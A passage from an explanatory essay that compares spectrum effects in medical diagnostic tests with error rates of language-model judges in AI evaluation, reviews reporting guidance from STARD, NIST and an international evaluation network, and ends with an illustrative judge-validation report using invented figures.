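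*An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* gives two reasons why a test's accuracy can differ between populations. Most tests turn a continuous measurement into a yes or no, and populations differ in how severe the disease is. A test will usually detect advanced disease more often than mild disease, so its sensitivity will be higher in a hospital full of very sick patients. Specificity depends on what other conditions the people without the disease have. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* (2009) notes that researchers report changes in sensitivity much less often, although it found such changes in tests for the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*.

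A test developed where a disease is common will typically have lower sensitivity and higher specificity where the disease is rare, according to Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*. For a judge, wrong answers correspond to the disease, so a judge validated on weak models, which are often wrong, may miss a larger share of a strong model's mistakes.

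Suppose a judge rejects 95% of obviously wrong answers and 50% of plausible wrong ones. If 80% of a weak model's mistakes are obvious, the judge will reject 86% of that model's mistakes. If only 20% of a strong model's mistakes are obvious, it will reject 59% of them. The same judge's specificity is therefore 27 points lower on the strong model.

The effect can be very large. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (2021) cites a meta-analysis of magnetic resonance imaging for ruptured breast implants, in which accuracy was 14 times higher in studies that included patients with symptoms. A percentage could hardly rise that much, so the figure presumably refers to the diagnostic odds ratio, the odds of a positive result in people with the condition divided by the odds in people without it. For example, the ratio could differ 14-fold if sensitivity and specificity were both 93% in one group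 of studies and both 78% in the other. The studies may also have differed in other ways, so the patients may not explain the whole gap.

A test's sensitivity or specificity can change without changing what a positive result means. In *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, Elie and Coste (2008) studied cervical smear tests in 1,781 women. Age, study setting and human papillomavirus test result all affected the smear's sensitivity or specificity. But these factors didn't always affect its likelihood ratios, which determine how much a result should change a doctor's estimate of the risk. They use the term "spectrum bias" only when the likelihood ratios change too.

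This distinction is less reassuring in AI evaluation. A judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones has a likelihood ratio of 9 for acceptance, and so does one that accepts 45% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Acceptance is equally strong evidence that an answer is right in both cases. But for a model that is right 70% of the time, the first pair of rates gives a pass rate of 66% and the second gives 33%. A judge with the first pair of rates on one model and the second on another would make two equally good models look very different.

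Medical researchers have responded partly through reporting rules. Under the 2015 Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies (STARD), researchers should describe how severe the disease was in patients who had it and what other diagnoses the remaining patients had. They should also report any analyses of how accuracy varied, distinguishing planned analyses from exploratory ones. For an AI judge, the equivalent would be to describe the right and wrong answers in the validation study.

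*Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies* (2021) set out the plan for STARD-AI, a version of the STARD guideline for AI that followed in 2025. It warned that much of the evidence for diagnostic algorithms had been published without AI-specific guidelines, which made it hard to judge the quality of studies or compare their results. Reporting rules help doctors see whether a study's patients resemble their own, though they can't make a test work equally well on everyone.

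### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance on AI evaluation covers parts of this problem but is weaker on judges' accuracy. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. The Princeton comment quotes the draft as advising evaluators to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results". It also describes a practice of qualifying claims and notes that high-stakes assessments may focus on the worst case. Item-level results would let readers calculate a judge's accuracy in their own context, but only if the evaluator also published reference labels.

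NFHA and 17 other organisations told NIST that evaluations in areas such as housing and lending should report a system's performance separately for each group protected by civil rights law. The Princeton researchers also recommended reporting results by task difficulty, along with the variation between repeated runs. Both proposals are mainly about the system under test, but the judge's accuracy would need the same breakdown. If a judge's error rates differ between groups, a breakdown of its scores could show a disparity that doesn't exist or hide one that does.

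The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of official bodies whose ten members include the US, the UK and the European Union, published guidance in July 2026. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* recommends validating language-model judges against human judgments on "a representative sample". It also recommends checking the judge for bias, keeping records of its verdicts, and considering several judges or prediction-powered inference. Its advice on judges doesn't include a separate accuracy figure for each model.

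A judge can have different error rates on two models even when it uses the same prompt for both, as in Fiedler's biology test. The network's guidance is therefore too optimistic when it says that using the same criteria and graders ensures that evaluators are comparing the outputs and not differences in how they are judged.

NIST raises the broader problem in its list of research questions, saying that some evaluation results are "unjustifiably generalized beyond the test setting" and asking how far results carry over from one domain to another. Official bodies could require evaluators to report a judge's sensitivity and specificity on the model under test whenever a decision depends on the judge's scores. There is a precedent for this rule, since the 2014 testing Standards already call for precision by subgroup.

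### A model report

The following example, with invented figures, is for a company deciding whether to release a new customer-service model. The format draws on Fiedler's checklist for reporting the judge's error rates, the calibration design and the sources of uncertainty, and adds a breakdown by context.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Release the model if at least 70% of its answers are right |
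| Judge | One fixed version of a language model, with the full prompt and settings attached |
| Earlier validation | 92% accuracy on 12 older models, none of which wrote long answers |
| Cases | 4,000 answers to real customer questions, half short and half long |
| Contexts | Short and long answers, chosen before labelling because long answers had caused errors in a pilot |
| Reference labels | 400 randomly chosen answers, 200 of each length; two people labelled each without seeing the judge's verdict, and a third settled disagreements (6%) |
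| Uncertainty | 95% intervals for the choice of answers; they don't cover repeated runs of the judge or mistakes in the labels |

The results give the counts as well as the percentages, so that readers can combine them with other data.

| Result | Short answers | Long answers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 160 of 200 (74–85%) | 140 of 200 (63–76%) | 300 of 400 (71–79%) |
| Right answers accepted (sensitivity) | 152 of 160 (90–97%) | 126 of 140 (84–94%) | 278 of 300 (89–95%) |
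| Wrong answers rejected (specificity) | 34 of 40 (71–93%) | 36 of 60 (47–71%) | 70 of 100 (60–78%) |
| Youden's J | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Judge's accuracy | 93% | 81% | 87% |

The judge accepted 78% of the 3,600 unlabelled answers. PPI++ combines those verdicts with the labels to estimate that 76% of all the model's answers are right, with an interval from 72% to 79%. The model therefore meets the requirement overall. It also meets it on short answers, but the result for long answers is inconclusive. Their true accuracy could be well below 70%, and the judge accepted 24 of the 60 wrong long answers.

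The report should state that these error rates apply only to this model and these kinds of questions. The company can't use them to rank this model against another until someone has labelled the other model's answers too. To compare two prompts, it would need a matched audit like Crayton's. The company should also repeat the validation if the judge changes. NFHA warns that a provider can withdraw a judge model and break the evaluation, so it recommends planning for a replacement. If the company keeps the 400 labelled answers, it can test a new judge on them without paying for new labels.
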